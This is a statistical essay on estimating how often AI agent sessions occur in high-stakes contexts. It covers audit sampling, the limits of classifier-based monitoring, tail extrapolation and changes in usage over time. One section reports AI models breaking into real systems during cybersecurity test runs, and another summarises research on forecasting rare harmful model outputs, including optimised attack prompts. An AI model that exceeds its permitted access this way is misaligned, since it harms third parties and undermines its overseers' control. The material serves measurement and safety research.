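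This is sensible for tracking a trend but less so for estimating a level, because nearly a tenth of the counted cases can be false. An analyst can check the share of false cases without reading many ordinary sessions, by having people review a random selection of those the model labelled high-stakes. Missed cases are harder to rule out. In one policy area, the share of violations that individual language models caught ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's share to 4 points above it, so changing the model could change the measured rate.

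Most of the design would transfer to agent sessions. A provider could replace views with tool calls to estimate the share of calls made in high-stakes sessions, or leave that factor out to estimate the share of sessions that are high-stakes. One stored sample could also give separate rates for each product or industry, as Pinterest's does for countries and parts of its site.

The risk score would need more work because Pinterest's models detect content that breaks rules, and an agent that updates a payment system with its owner's permission doesn't break any. A useful score would have to draw on signs of autonomy and permissions, such as auto-approval settings or tools that can send money. Labelling is also harder, since a reviewer can see the whole of a picture, but the permissions that make a session high-stakes may never appear in its transcript.

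### Why unflagged sessions dominate the uncertainty

In a hypothetical month with 10 million sessions, 10,000 are high-stakes. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 108,900 sessions, of which 9,000 are high-stakes. The other 1,000 high-stakes sessions are among the 9,891,100 it didn't flag.

If reviewers read 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged sessions, they will find about 165 cases among the flagged sessions and probably none among the rest. The raw share is 165 in 4,000, or 4.1%, 41 times the true rate. *Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* warns of this kind of bias when an analysis ignores how the sample was drawn. Weighting each flagged case by 54.45 gives an estimate of about 9,000 cases.

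The table compares three ways to use 4,000 reviews, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Sessions reviewed | Approximate 95% margin around 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 4,000 at random | ±9,800 |
| 2,000 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | ±4,600 |
| 930 flagged, 3,070 unflagged | ±4,000 |

With the even split, unflagged sessions contribute about 92% of the variance, although they contain only 10% of the high-stakes cases. The split that gives the most precise estimate therefore assigns over three quarters of the reviews to unflagged sessions. Each flagged session is still about 27 times as likely to be selected as each unflagged one.

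These margins rely on a bell curve, which fits badly when the expected number of cases is well below one. An exact limit is more informative. If reviewers find no cases in n random unflagged sessions, the 95% upper limit on the number missed is

9,891,100 × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

With n = 2,000, this is about 14,800. The flagged sessions contain about 9,000 cases, plus or minus 1,300 if reviewers read 2,000 of those sessions, so the unflagged sessions could contain more cases than the classifier caught.

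Lowering the limit to 1,000 would take about 30,000 audits that find no cases. That result is unlikely if 1,000 cases really are missing, because 30,000 audits would find about three of them on average, and three finds would put the limit at about 2,600. An audit can usually confirm a limit of 1,000 only if the true number is far smaller.

Reading more flagged sessions can't replace auditing unflagged ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from flagged items alone put no useful limit on the number missed. The labels on flagged sessions would be the same even if every unflagged session were high-stakes. They also prove that ruling out m missed cases takes a number of audits roughly proportional to the number of unflagged items divided by m, even for a method that uses earlier results to choose each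 item.

The guarantees hold only if the audit labels are error-free and nobody changes the classifier in response to the audit. If a team uses the cases the classifier missed to improve it, the team needs a fresh audit sample to measure the new version.

Lawyers have long faced this problem when software selects which documents they read for a court case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's odd preference for samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate the share of unread documents that are relevant to within two percentage points. Two percent of the unflagged sessions would be about 198,000 sessions. That margin applies when the share is near 50%, but even if a sample of 2,399 sessions contained no cases, there could still be up to about 12,300 cases among the unflagged sessions. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) likewise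 notes that estimates of what a search missed are least reliable when the unread group is large and relevant documents are rare.

Dividing the unflagged sessions by score makes better use of the reviews if the score is informative. Suppose 500,000 of them have middling scores and contain 900 of the 1,000 missed cases. Reading 10,000 of these would find about 18 cases and give an estimate of 900, plus or minus about 400. Reading 20,000 of the low-scored remainder and finding nothing would put an upper limit of about 1,400 on the cases there. The total is still 30,000 reviews, but most of the missed cases have an estimate instead of only an upper limit.

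Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged sessions mixed together. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that the error has no limit when assessors know or can guess a document's previous label. A separate pile of unflagged sessions would also contain almost no real cases, and Epping and colleagues found that people miss the most when real cases are rare.

### Counting pregnancies in crash reports

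In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) set out to count Texas crashes involving a pregnant person. Police record pregnancy only in written narratives, so Rafe and Das ran a word search on all 5,018,079 narratives from 2017 to 2025. The search flagged 6,840, and an AI model confirmed 5,333 of those. People then checked 174 of the flagged narratives without seeing the model's answers. This sample over-represented narratives the model was unsure about, so Rafe and Das weighted the results to correct for that.

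They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the flagged narratives, about 78% of which described a pregnancy. In the whole collection, only about one narrative in a thousand describes a pregnancy, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate would have greatly distorted the result.

To estimate how many cases the word search missed, they had the same model read 499,306 random unflagged narratives. It marked 45 as describing a pregnancy, and people confirmed 14 of the 42 they checked. Scaled up, this implies about 148 missed cases and a total of 5,467 (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577).

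The interval is narrow because Rafe and Das assume that the model found every pregnancy in the unflagged narratives it read. They tested this by having people read 1,446 narratives the model had not marked, including all 546 with a score of at least 0.10, and found no pregnancies. They also searched the 456,920 narratives with the lowest score for 27 more terms, such as "midwife" and "prenatal". Two narratives matched, and neither described a pregnancy.

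They argue, with slight exaggeration, that a random sample of practical size from those lowest-scored narratives would have set no upper limit on missed cases. Finding no cases in 2,000 random unflagged narratives would have allowed about 7,500 missed ones, more than their whole total. Lowering that limit to 150 would take a sample of about 100,000 narratives. Without such an audit, the estimate depends on the model. If the model found only half of the pregnancies the search missed, the total would be 5,615, just above the top of the published interval.

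The assumption is plausible for pregnancy because police officers nearly always use the word. The letters "pregnan" alone matched 5,318 narratives. High-stakes contexts have no such marker, because a command to update a database can look the same on a practice copy and on the live system.

Rafe and Das also count only crashes in which an officer wrote the pregnancy down, which by their estimate covers just 2.6% to 3.1% of the pregnant drivers one would expect. A count of sessions whose transcripts mention a live system would likewise miss sessions in which an agent could change the system but nobody mentioned it.

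### When a low-scored case proves real

In the invented month, each of the 2,000 unflagged sessions in an audit has a weight of 4,946. If the estimate for flagged sessions is exactly right, about 82% of audits find no missed cases, and the estimated total is 9,000. About 17% find one missed case, which raises the estimate to 13,900. The estimates average 10,000, the true total, but no single audit can produce that number.

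The jumps are smaller when sampling rates differ less between groups. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of how companies describe their use of AI, reports an initial audit of 200 passages from a pilot of 2,000. The audit covered 120 of the 223 passages that the models had labelled positive and 59 of the 1,740 that had received no positive vote. If each passage were weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, a real case in the second group would count as 29.5 passages and one in the first as about 1.9. That is a ratio of 16 to one, compared with 91 to one in the invented month.

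Reviewers should check the label of any heavily weighted case. Dobi and colleagues have experts review the cases that most influence a suspicious rise before accepting the rise as real. Rechecking positives can't recover missed cases, so reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the heavily weighted sessions labeled ordinary.

Some analysts cap the weights. In the example, a cap of 500 would limit each jump to 500 sessions, but the estimates would then average about 9,100 and leave out most of the missed cases. It is better to prevent extreme weights by raising the minimum chance of selection. If a case with an extreme weight still appears, the analyst can report the estimate with and without it.

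### Sampling users and then sessions

It may be easier to choose users first and then some of each user's sessions. A reviewer who reads ten sessions from one account has to learn only once what its agent is connected to. The chance of selecting a session is then

chance of selecting the user × chance of selecting the session, given the user

Suppose a researcher selects 1% of users at random and reads ten sessions from each. A session from a user with ten sessions has a 1% chance of selection and a weight of 100. A session from a user with 500 sessions has a 0.02% chance and a weight of 5,000, so a single high-stakes session from a heavy user can dominate the estimate. Selecting users with probability proportional to their number of sessions solves this by giving every session the same weight. The user with 500 sessions is then 50 times as likely to be chosen as the user with ten. A provider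 can also include all the heaviest users, as in certainty sampling.

One user's sessions tend to resemble each other, so sampling several per user gives less information than sampling the same number of independent sessions. If the intracluster correlation is 0.5, which is possible for agents that each do a single job, ten sessions per user give a design effect of 5.5. A sample of 2,000 sessions would then give about as much information as 360 independent ones.

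This design alone doesn't show how many users ever have a high-stakes session. If five of a user's 500 sessions are high-stakes, a random sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including one. Dobi and colleagues leave the equivalent measure, the share of users who saw any violating content, to future work.

### When nobody may read the transcripts

All these designs need people to check at least some labels, which privacy rules at AI companies often prevent. In its study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic could not inspect the calls, so it checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. Claude's error rates on internal data may not hold for customers' agents.

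Outside researchers face the same obstacle. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each had Claude answer questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams saw only the resulting categories and their sizes. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had misled Claude.

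The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. This category is much broader than high-stakes contexts, and the pilot excluded business and API customers. Nobody could read a sample of the conversations, so it is also unclear how many a careful person would have classified as consequential.

Privacy rules can make flagged conversations easier to obtain than unflagged ones. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may use conversations from consumer accounts for safety research if its safety classifiers flag them, even when users have not agreed to help improve its models. An audit of missed cases, however, needs unflagged conversations. Auditing only users who have agreed would leave everyone else with no chance of selection,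 which weighting cannot correct.

Some transcripts don't exist by the time an auditor could ask for them. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, which would have left some transcripts to sample. But CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the rule for those models after business customers objected.

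Removing personal details before review is not fully reliable. Rafe and Das received narratives with names and telephone numbers already replaced, then ran a second automatic pass. A further screen still flagged identifying details in 152 of the 407 narratives they had people read. Longer narratives tend to contain both more identifiers and more detail about pregnancy, so they kept the flagged ones to avoid distorting the error rates. Agent transcripts present a similar problem, because those that contain passwords for live systems are the most sensitive to share and among the most likely to be high-stakes.

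A provider could label sessions automatically as they happen and store only the label, the score and the chance of selection. This would give an apparent rate without anyone reading a transcript, but it would not measure the labeller's mistakes. To estimate those, the provider could select sessions at random and ask the customers who own them to check the labels, since customers are allowed to read their own records. However, the least careful customers might be the least likely to reply. Planted test sessions with known answers don't depend on customer replies, but they measure sensitivity only to the kinds of high-stakes context their designers thought to include.

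## Few or no observed cases: bounds and extrapolation

Even a well-designed sample may contain no examples of the most dangerous contexts, such as an agent that can move millions of dollars without approval. Finding none limits how high the rate could plausibly be, but doesn't mean that the rate is zero. To say more, an analyst has to extrapolate from cases that came close.

### The rule of three

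Suppose reviewers label n independent turns and find no cases. If the true rate is p, each turn has a probability of 1 − p of being ordinary, so the probability of finding no cases at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

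upper limit ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good even for small samples. With 100 turns, it gives an upper bound of 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 independent turns without finding a case.

Very different rates can produce zero observed cases, so the upper limit of 3/n is not an estimate of the rate. We would expect zero cases in 100,000 turns if the true rate were 1 in 10 million, but we would also see zero 37% of the time if the rate were 1 in 100,000. If reviewers recognise only half of the real cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

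### Exact intervals for small counts

When reviewers find a few cases, the usual formula of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors works badly, because small counts don't follow a bell curve. An exact interval instead contains the rates that are compatible with the count. At its upper end, a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% probability, and at its lower end, a count this high or higher would have that probability.

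The number of cases of a rare category in a large sample closely follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of finding k cases is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!. If reviewers find three cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for m is 8.77, because at that value the probability of finding three or fewer cases is e⁻⁸·⁷⁷ × (1 + 8.77 + 8.77²/2 + 8.77³/6) = 0.025. Dividing 8.77 by the number of turns in the sample gives the upper limit on the rate.

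| Cases found | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | Bell-curve interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | −0.4 to 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 to 16.2 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 19.3 to 40.7 |

The upper end in the first row is 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three allows the whole 5% at the upper end. Either convention is fine if the analyst says which one they used.

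### When the turns are not independent

The rule of three assumes independent draws. If an analyst labels a million tool calls and finds no cases, the upper limit is 3 in a million, or about 1 in 333,000. But if the calls come from 5,000 customers of very unequal size, the design effect could be about 260, and the million calls would give only as much information as about 3,850 independent ones. The limit would then be 3/3,850, or about 1 in 1,300.

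As with the margins of error for clustered calls, the wider limit of 1 in 1,300 applies to agent use in general. The limit of 1 in 333,000 still holds for one provider's traffic if the analyst sampled the calls at random from that traffic.

The analyst also has to assume the design effect, because it depends on how strongly cases cluster within customers, which a sample without cases can't show. Counting customers instead of calls avoids this assumption. If none of 5,000 randomly chosen customers has an agent of the dangerous kind, at most about 1 in 1,700 customers does. This bound holds only if the sampled calls would have revealed such an agent. It also doesn't limit the share of calls, since those customers could be among the heaviest users.

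### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

In a real example of a small count, Anthropic initially found three intrusions in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. That is a rate of 1 in 47,000, with an exact interval from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. Calling the intrusions break-outs would be misleading, because the internet connection was already open.

The interval is probably too narrow. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company in the same exercise. That exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so every run of it carried the same risk. If incidents depend mainly on flaws in particular exercises, the relevant sample size is the number of distinct exercises, which is presumably far below 141,006.

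The choice of denominator matters even more. Counting the fourth incident and all 481 million transcripts from Anthropic's later search gives a rate of 1 in 120 million. That is about 2,600 times lower than 1 in 47,000, although both rates count the same three incidents and differ by only the fourth. The larger collection includes training logs and many tests unrelated to hacking.

Neither rate applies to ordinary use. The exercises instructed the models to break into computers, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A rate of 1 in 47,000 would give an absurd prediction of about 21,000 intrusions in the hypothetical month of one billion turns. The exercises could also miss dangers that arise only in ordinary work, such as an agent charging customers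 twice. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

The rule of three uses only the fact that no case appeared. If the analyst has measured something continuous, such as how long each turn lasted or how much money each agent could spend, they can also use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest observed values to still larger ones.

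Its most common method, peaks over threshold, discards everything below a high threshold u and fits a curve to the rest. For a wide range of distributions, values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

share above y = (share above u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how far values typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly very large values become rare. If ξ is positive, the far tail behaves like a Pareto distribution with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes the exponential e^(−(y − u)/σ). If ξ is negative, no value can exceed u − σ/ξ.

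The shape ξ strongly affects estimates far beyond the observed data. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than 45 minutes and σ is 22.5 minutes. If ξ is 0.5, about 9 turns in a million last longer than eight hours. If ξ is zero, about 4 in a trillion do. If ξ is −0.1, no turn can last longer than four and a half hours.

### The Hill estimator

When ξ is positive, the Hill estimator is a simple way to estimate it. The analyst divides each value above the threshold by the threshold, takes the logarithms and averages them. In an invented example, the threshold is 45 minutes and five turns exceed it, lasting 48, 54, 63, 81 and 170 minutes. The logarithms of the five ratios are 0.065, 0.182, 0.336, 0.588 and 1.329. Their average, 0.50, is the estimate of ξ, which gives a Pareto exponent of 2.

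Five values are far too few to estimate the exponent reliably. Removing the 170-minute turn lowers the average to 0.29 and raises the exponent to 3.4. The standard error of the estimate of ξ is roughly ξ divided by the square root of the number of values above the threshold. With 100 such values and an estimated exponent of 2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4. An exponent of 1.6 implies that 23 turns in a million last longer than eight hours, while 2.4 implies 3 in a million.

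Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, compare the Hill estimator with maximum likelihood, which uses the σ and ξ that make the observed values most probable. The Hill estimator has a smaller variance, but it assumes that ξ is positive, so it can't detect an upper limit. Adding a constant to every value also changes its result, so including a fixed start-up time in turn lengths would change the estimated tail.

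### Choosing the threshold

Too high a threshold leaves few values and makes the estimate noisy, while too low a threshold lets ordinary cases influence the estimated shape of the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold.

Many of these procedures use the fact that if the generalised Pareto distribution fits above one threshold, it also fits above every higher one, with the same ξ. An analyst can therefore estimate ξ at a series of thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimates stop changing. The analyst can also plot the average amount by which values above each threshold exceed it, which should follow a straight line once the threshold is high enough.

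These plots are hard to read. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) points out that the estimates at neighbouring thresholds depend on each other and become more uncertain as the threshold rises. A stretch of the plot may look stable because its estimates use nearly the same data.

Belzile and Davison illustrate the difficulty of choosing a threshold with 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. Their candidate thresholds ranged from 13.6 millimetres, with 663 totals above it, to 65.5 millimetres, with 17. The plot of average excesses appeared to settle down near 50 millimetres, but an automated version of the same method chose 13.6. The choice hardly affected the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rainfall expected once in 100 years, but the estimate based on Hill's method rose steadily as the threshold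 fell. It is therefore worth checking whether the final answer, and not only ξ, is stable across thresholds.

They also recommend having at least about 20 values above the threshold and using a smaller fraction of the data as the sample grows. A fixed rule such as "the top 5%" would include too many ordinary turns in a sample of millions.

Heavy users complicate these estimates because one customer's agent may produce hundreds of long turns for the same reason. Hydrologists traditionally handled a similar problem by keeping only the highest value from each storm. Keeping only each user's longest turn would reduce the clustering, but the result would describe the share of users who ever have a turn above a given length, not the share of turns above it.

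### How often does a turn last longer than eight hours?

In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and that, in early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile was just over 45 minutes. Suppose the figures are exactly 45 seconds and 45 minutes, and we want to estimate how many turns last longer than eight hours, long enough to run overnight.

A log-normal curve can be fitted from just the median turn length, 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile, 45 minutes. The logarithm of turn length then follows a bell curve, whose 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median. Since 45 minutes is 60 times the median, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(60)/3.09 = 1.325. Eight hours is 640 times the median, or ln(640)/1.325 = 4.88 standard deviations above it. Under this curve, about 5 turns in 10 million would last at least that long.

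A Pareto tail that starts at 45 minutes gives

share above 8 hours = 0.001 × (45/480)ᵃ

which is about 9 in a million if the exponent a is 2, and about 94 in a million if it is 1.

| Assumed tail | Turns per million over 90 minutes | Over 4 hours | Over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 151 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 250 | 35 | 9 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 500 | 188 | 94 |

On all three curves, 1,000 turns in a million last longer than 45 minutes, but the estimated share lasting longer than eight hours differs by a factor of more than 170. In the invented month of one billion turns, the curves imply roughly 500, 9,000 and 94,000 overnight turns.

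The provider could easily distinguish the three curves by counting the turns longer than 90 minutes in a sample of a million independent turns. An outsider who knows only the median and the 99.9th percentile can't do this, but publishing one more percentile, such as the 99.99th, would help a great deal.

Choosing the wrong family of curves produces an error even with plenty of data. If turn lengths were log-normal, the Hill estimator with a threshold of 45 minutes would give an exponent of about 2.7 in a very large sample. The extrapolated share above eight hours would then be 1.6 in a million, three times the true share.

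### Time limits and the difference between length and stakes

Product rules can invalidate any of these fits. If a product stops every turn after six hours, none last longer than eight, whatever the curve predicts, and data below two hours wouldn't reveal the limit. A negative ξ can represent a maximum, but only when values become gradually rarer as they approach it, whereas a sudden cut-off leaves the distribution below it unchanged.

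Time limits can also change the number of long turns without changing the work being done. An agent that must stop after six hours may resume automatically from its saved files, so a ten-hour job appears as two shorter turns. A new feature for scheduling overnight work could instead create many long turns that no one would have expected from the old data. The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, whereas the runs in Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

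Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because faster models finish the same work sooner. It notes that one of its models has a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If every turn became 2.5 times shorter, then under a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the number of turns longer than eight hours would fall from 9 to 1.4 per million, even though agents were doing the same work. Splitting a job among several agents working at once would also shorten turns.

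Length is an even weaker proxy for stakes. An agent can transfer a company's money in ten seconds or spend nine hours running tests on a disposable machine. In the invented month, 4,000 turns in every million are high-stakes. If every turn longer than eight hours were high-stakes, those turns would account for only 94 of the 4,000, even under the heaviest of the three tails.

The largest payment an agent can make without approval, or the number of customer records it can delete, would be a better quantity to extrapolate than a risk score from 1 to 10. These quantities measure potential harm directly, though providers often lack data on them. The risk score is unsuitable because it cannot exceed 10, and its highest values may cover harms of very different sizes.

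### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The same kind of extrapolation can forecast rare failures of a model. Failures are behaviours rather than contexts, but forecasting them is a useful test of the method because researchers can check the forecasts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a query the model almost always refuses may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. These probabilities measure how close each query comes to causing a failure, even if no failure occurs in the test.

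They convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries above a score) = intercept − slope × score

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives

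score that one query in n exceeds = (intercept + log n) / slope

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line passes through a score of −1.5 at one query in 100 and −1.0 at one in 1,000. These scores mean that the queries produce the behaviour 1.1% and 6.6% of the time, respectively. The score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity, so the line reaches 0 at one query in 100,000. The forecast is that this query would produce the behaviour 37% of the time.

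To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of several dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six.

Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

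They also forecast the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. They did this only where the true share was less than one over the size of the test set, so a typical test set would contain none of these queries, or perhaps one. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. That is much more informative than the rule of three, which could only show that the share was below 0.3%. A bell curve fitted to all the scores, instead of only the highest ten, was wrong by about four orders of magnitude because ordinary queries determined its shape.

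### When the test set lacks a kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries a deployed model will receive. This held in their experiments because the same prompt produced both sets. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that people use new models in new ways.

The method did worse on natural queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to WildChat prompts labeled toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, compared with only 34% of the time in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

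Mixed populations may explain the difference. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error in fitting the line usually makes the forecast slightly too high. But if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacks, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. Queries that one model writes about one substance are probably much more alike than prompts from thousands of people.

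A small sample can easily miss a rare kind of prompt entirely. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 randomly drawn prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 randomly drawn prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

Jones and colleagues mostly used stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of one specific sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Its estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This makes the score for each query more accurate,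 but it can't supply a score for a kind of query that nobody included.

An equivalent problem would arise for high-stakes contexts if a sample included agents at software companies and shops but none at banks. A curve fitted to the amounts the sampled agents could spend might describe those amounts very well and still misestimate the largest amounts in the target population by orders of magnitude.

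### Kinds of context nobody has seen

It is possible to estimate how much activity belongs to kinds that the sample missed, without knowing what they are. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

share belonging to unseen kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

This works because each session can be treated as if it were the next one drawn and compared with the rest of the sample. Its kind is new only if no other session is of that kind. The fraction of sessions for which this is true is a good guide to the chance that the next session will be of a new kind.

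Suppose reviewers find 200 high-stakes sessions and sort them into 30 kinds, such as changing live payment systems or editing patients' prescriptions. Twelve kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is 12/200, so about 6% of high-stakes sessions belong to kinds the reviewers haven't seen. If 0.1% of all sessions are high-stakes, the unseen kinds make up about 0.006% of all sessions, or 60 in a million.

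The margin of error is large. A standard approximation for the standard error uses both the number of kinds seen once, N₁, and the number seen twice, N₂:

standard error ≈ √(N₁ × (1 − N₁/n) + 2 × N₂) / n

With six kinds seen twice, this is √(12 × 0.94 + 12)/200 = 2.4%, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers divide use into kinds. If they treated every session as its own kind, the estimated unseen share would be 100%. If they grouped all financial work together, a new and much more dangerous form of it would not count as unseen. They should define the kinds before counting. Even then, the estimate covers only use that could have entered the sample, and reviewers can't tell from it how many kinds are unseen or how much harm those could do.

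Heavy users weaken the method because it requires independent draws. Suppose one company runs an unusual agent that adjusts a water plant's settings, and ten of its sessions enter the sample. This kind of use then appears ten times and doesn't count as rare, even though the reviewers found it only because the sample happened to include that company. If many kinds of use enter the sample this way, the estimate of the unseen share will be too low.

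Counting users instead of sessions largely avoids this. Suppose the 200 sessions come from 60 randomly chosen users, each of whom does only one kind of high-stakes work. The 12 kinds with a single session each have one user, and so do nine kinds with several sessions, for a total of 21. The estimate is then 21/60, so about 35% of users who do high-stakes work do a kind that the sample lacks, compared with 6% when counting by session. The 35% doesn't show how many sessions those users run. If one of them runs as many sessions as the biggest API customers, a single unseen kind could account for much of the high-stakes activity.

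## Frequencies that change while they are measured

A sample describes the period it came from, and agent use can change a lot before the results come out. The table shows four measures that changed quickly. None counts high-stakes contexts, but each tracks autonomy, permissions or tool use.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) | Anthropic |
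| Action tools as a share of MCP tool downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% (February 2026) | Stein |
| Share of OpenRouter tokens in responses that end in a tool call | 0.3% (January 2025) | 76.8% (September 2026) | Borri and colleagues |
| Individual Codex users who submitted a task worth over eight hours of human work that month | 2.1% (December 2025) | 25.6% (May 2026) | Johnston and colleagues |

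The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in duration, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable. Someone who tracked only average behaviour would have missed the change.

The OpenRouter share reached 15.4% in May 2025, dropped to 8.5% in June and stayed near that level until September. It then rose every month after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September. A forecast based on the summer of 2025 would have put the share at about 8.5% a year later, a ninth of the actual figure.

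Stein attributes the growth in action tools mainly to general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among tools from registered companies, action tools' share rose even further, from 21% to 71%.

The Codex figures imply a twelvefold rise. The paper's abstract says "nearly tenfold" since the start of the year, presumably because it starts from January. Part of the rise could come from people simply sending more requests, since one large task a month is enough to count a user. If users were alike and their requests independent, the average number of large tasks per user would be

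tasks per user = −ln(1 − share of users with at least one)

By this formula, tasks of over eight hours became 14 times as common per user. The share of users with at least one task of over an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%, which implies only 2.8 times as many such tasks per user. More requests of the same kind would have raised both rates by the same factor, so people were probably also giving the AI longer tasks. But a model estimated the task lengths, and its errors may have changed too.

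### Changes in users and changes in the mix

A frequency can change because existing users delegate differently, new users bring different work, or a change to the product or classifier alters what the records show. The overall figure doesn't distinguish these causes.

In Anthropic's study, the longest Claude Code turns became shorter after mid-January, as the user base doubled in about a month. New users could have caused this without anyone changing their habits. If they ran as many turns as existing users but no long ones, and the tail of turn lengths followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the 99.9th percentile would have fallen from 45 minutes to 32. The study reports about 42 minutes. The smaller drop may have occurred because new users ran fewer turns or some long ones, or because existing users' turns kept getting longer. According to the AI newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's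 chart also shows a rebound after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

The mix of users is changing at OpenAI too. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), people doing knowledge work other than software development made up about 20% of Codex users in June, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers.

In the following invented example, both groups grant more autonomy over six months, but the overall share of high-autonomy sessions falls.

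| Group | January sessions | High-autonomy | July sessions | High-autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 80,000 | 40% | 100,000 | 45% |
| Office workers | 20,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 15% |
| All | 100,000 | 34% | 400,000 | 22.5% |

The overall share falls by 11.5 percentage points because office workers, who grant less autonomy, went from a fifth of sessions to three quarters. An analyst can separate the two effects:

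change in overall rate = sum of (old share of sessions × change in rate) + sum of (change in share of sessions × new rate)

The first sum holds the mix constant and gives a rise of 5 points, from 34% to 39%. The second gives a fall of 16.5 points due to the changing mix. Using the new shares in the first sum and the old rates in the second is equally valid. It gives the same answer here only because both groups' rates rose by the same amount. The answers can differ in other cases, so an analyst should report which version they used.

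Following a fixed cohort gives similar information without requiring the analyst to know which groups matter. If each of January's users kept the same number of sessions and changed as their group did, their combined rate would rise from 34% to 39%. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) likewise followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so new hires can't explain that rise.

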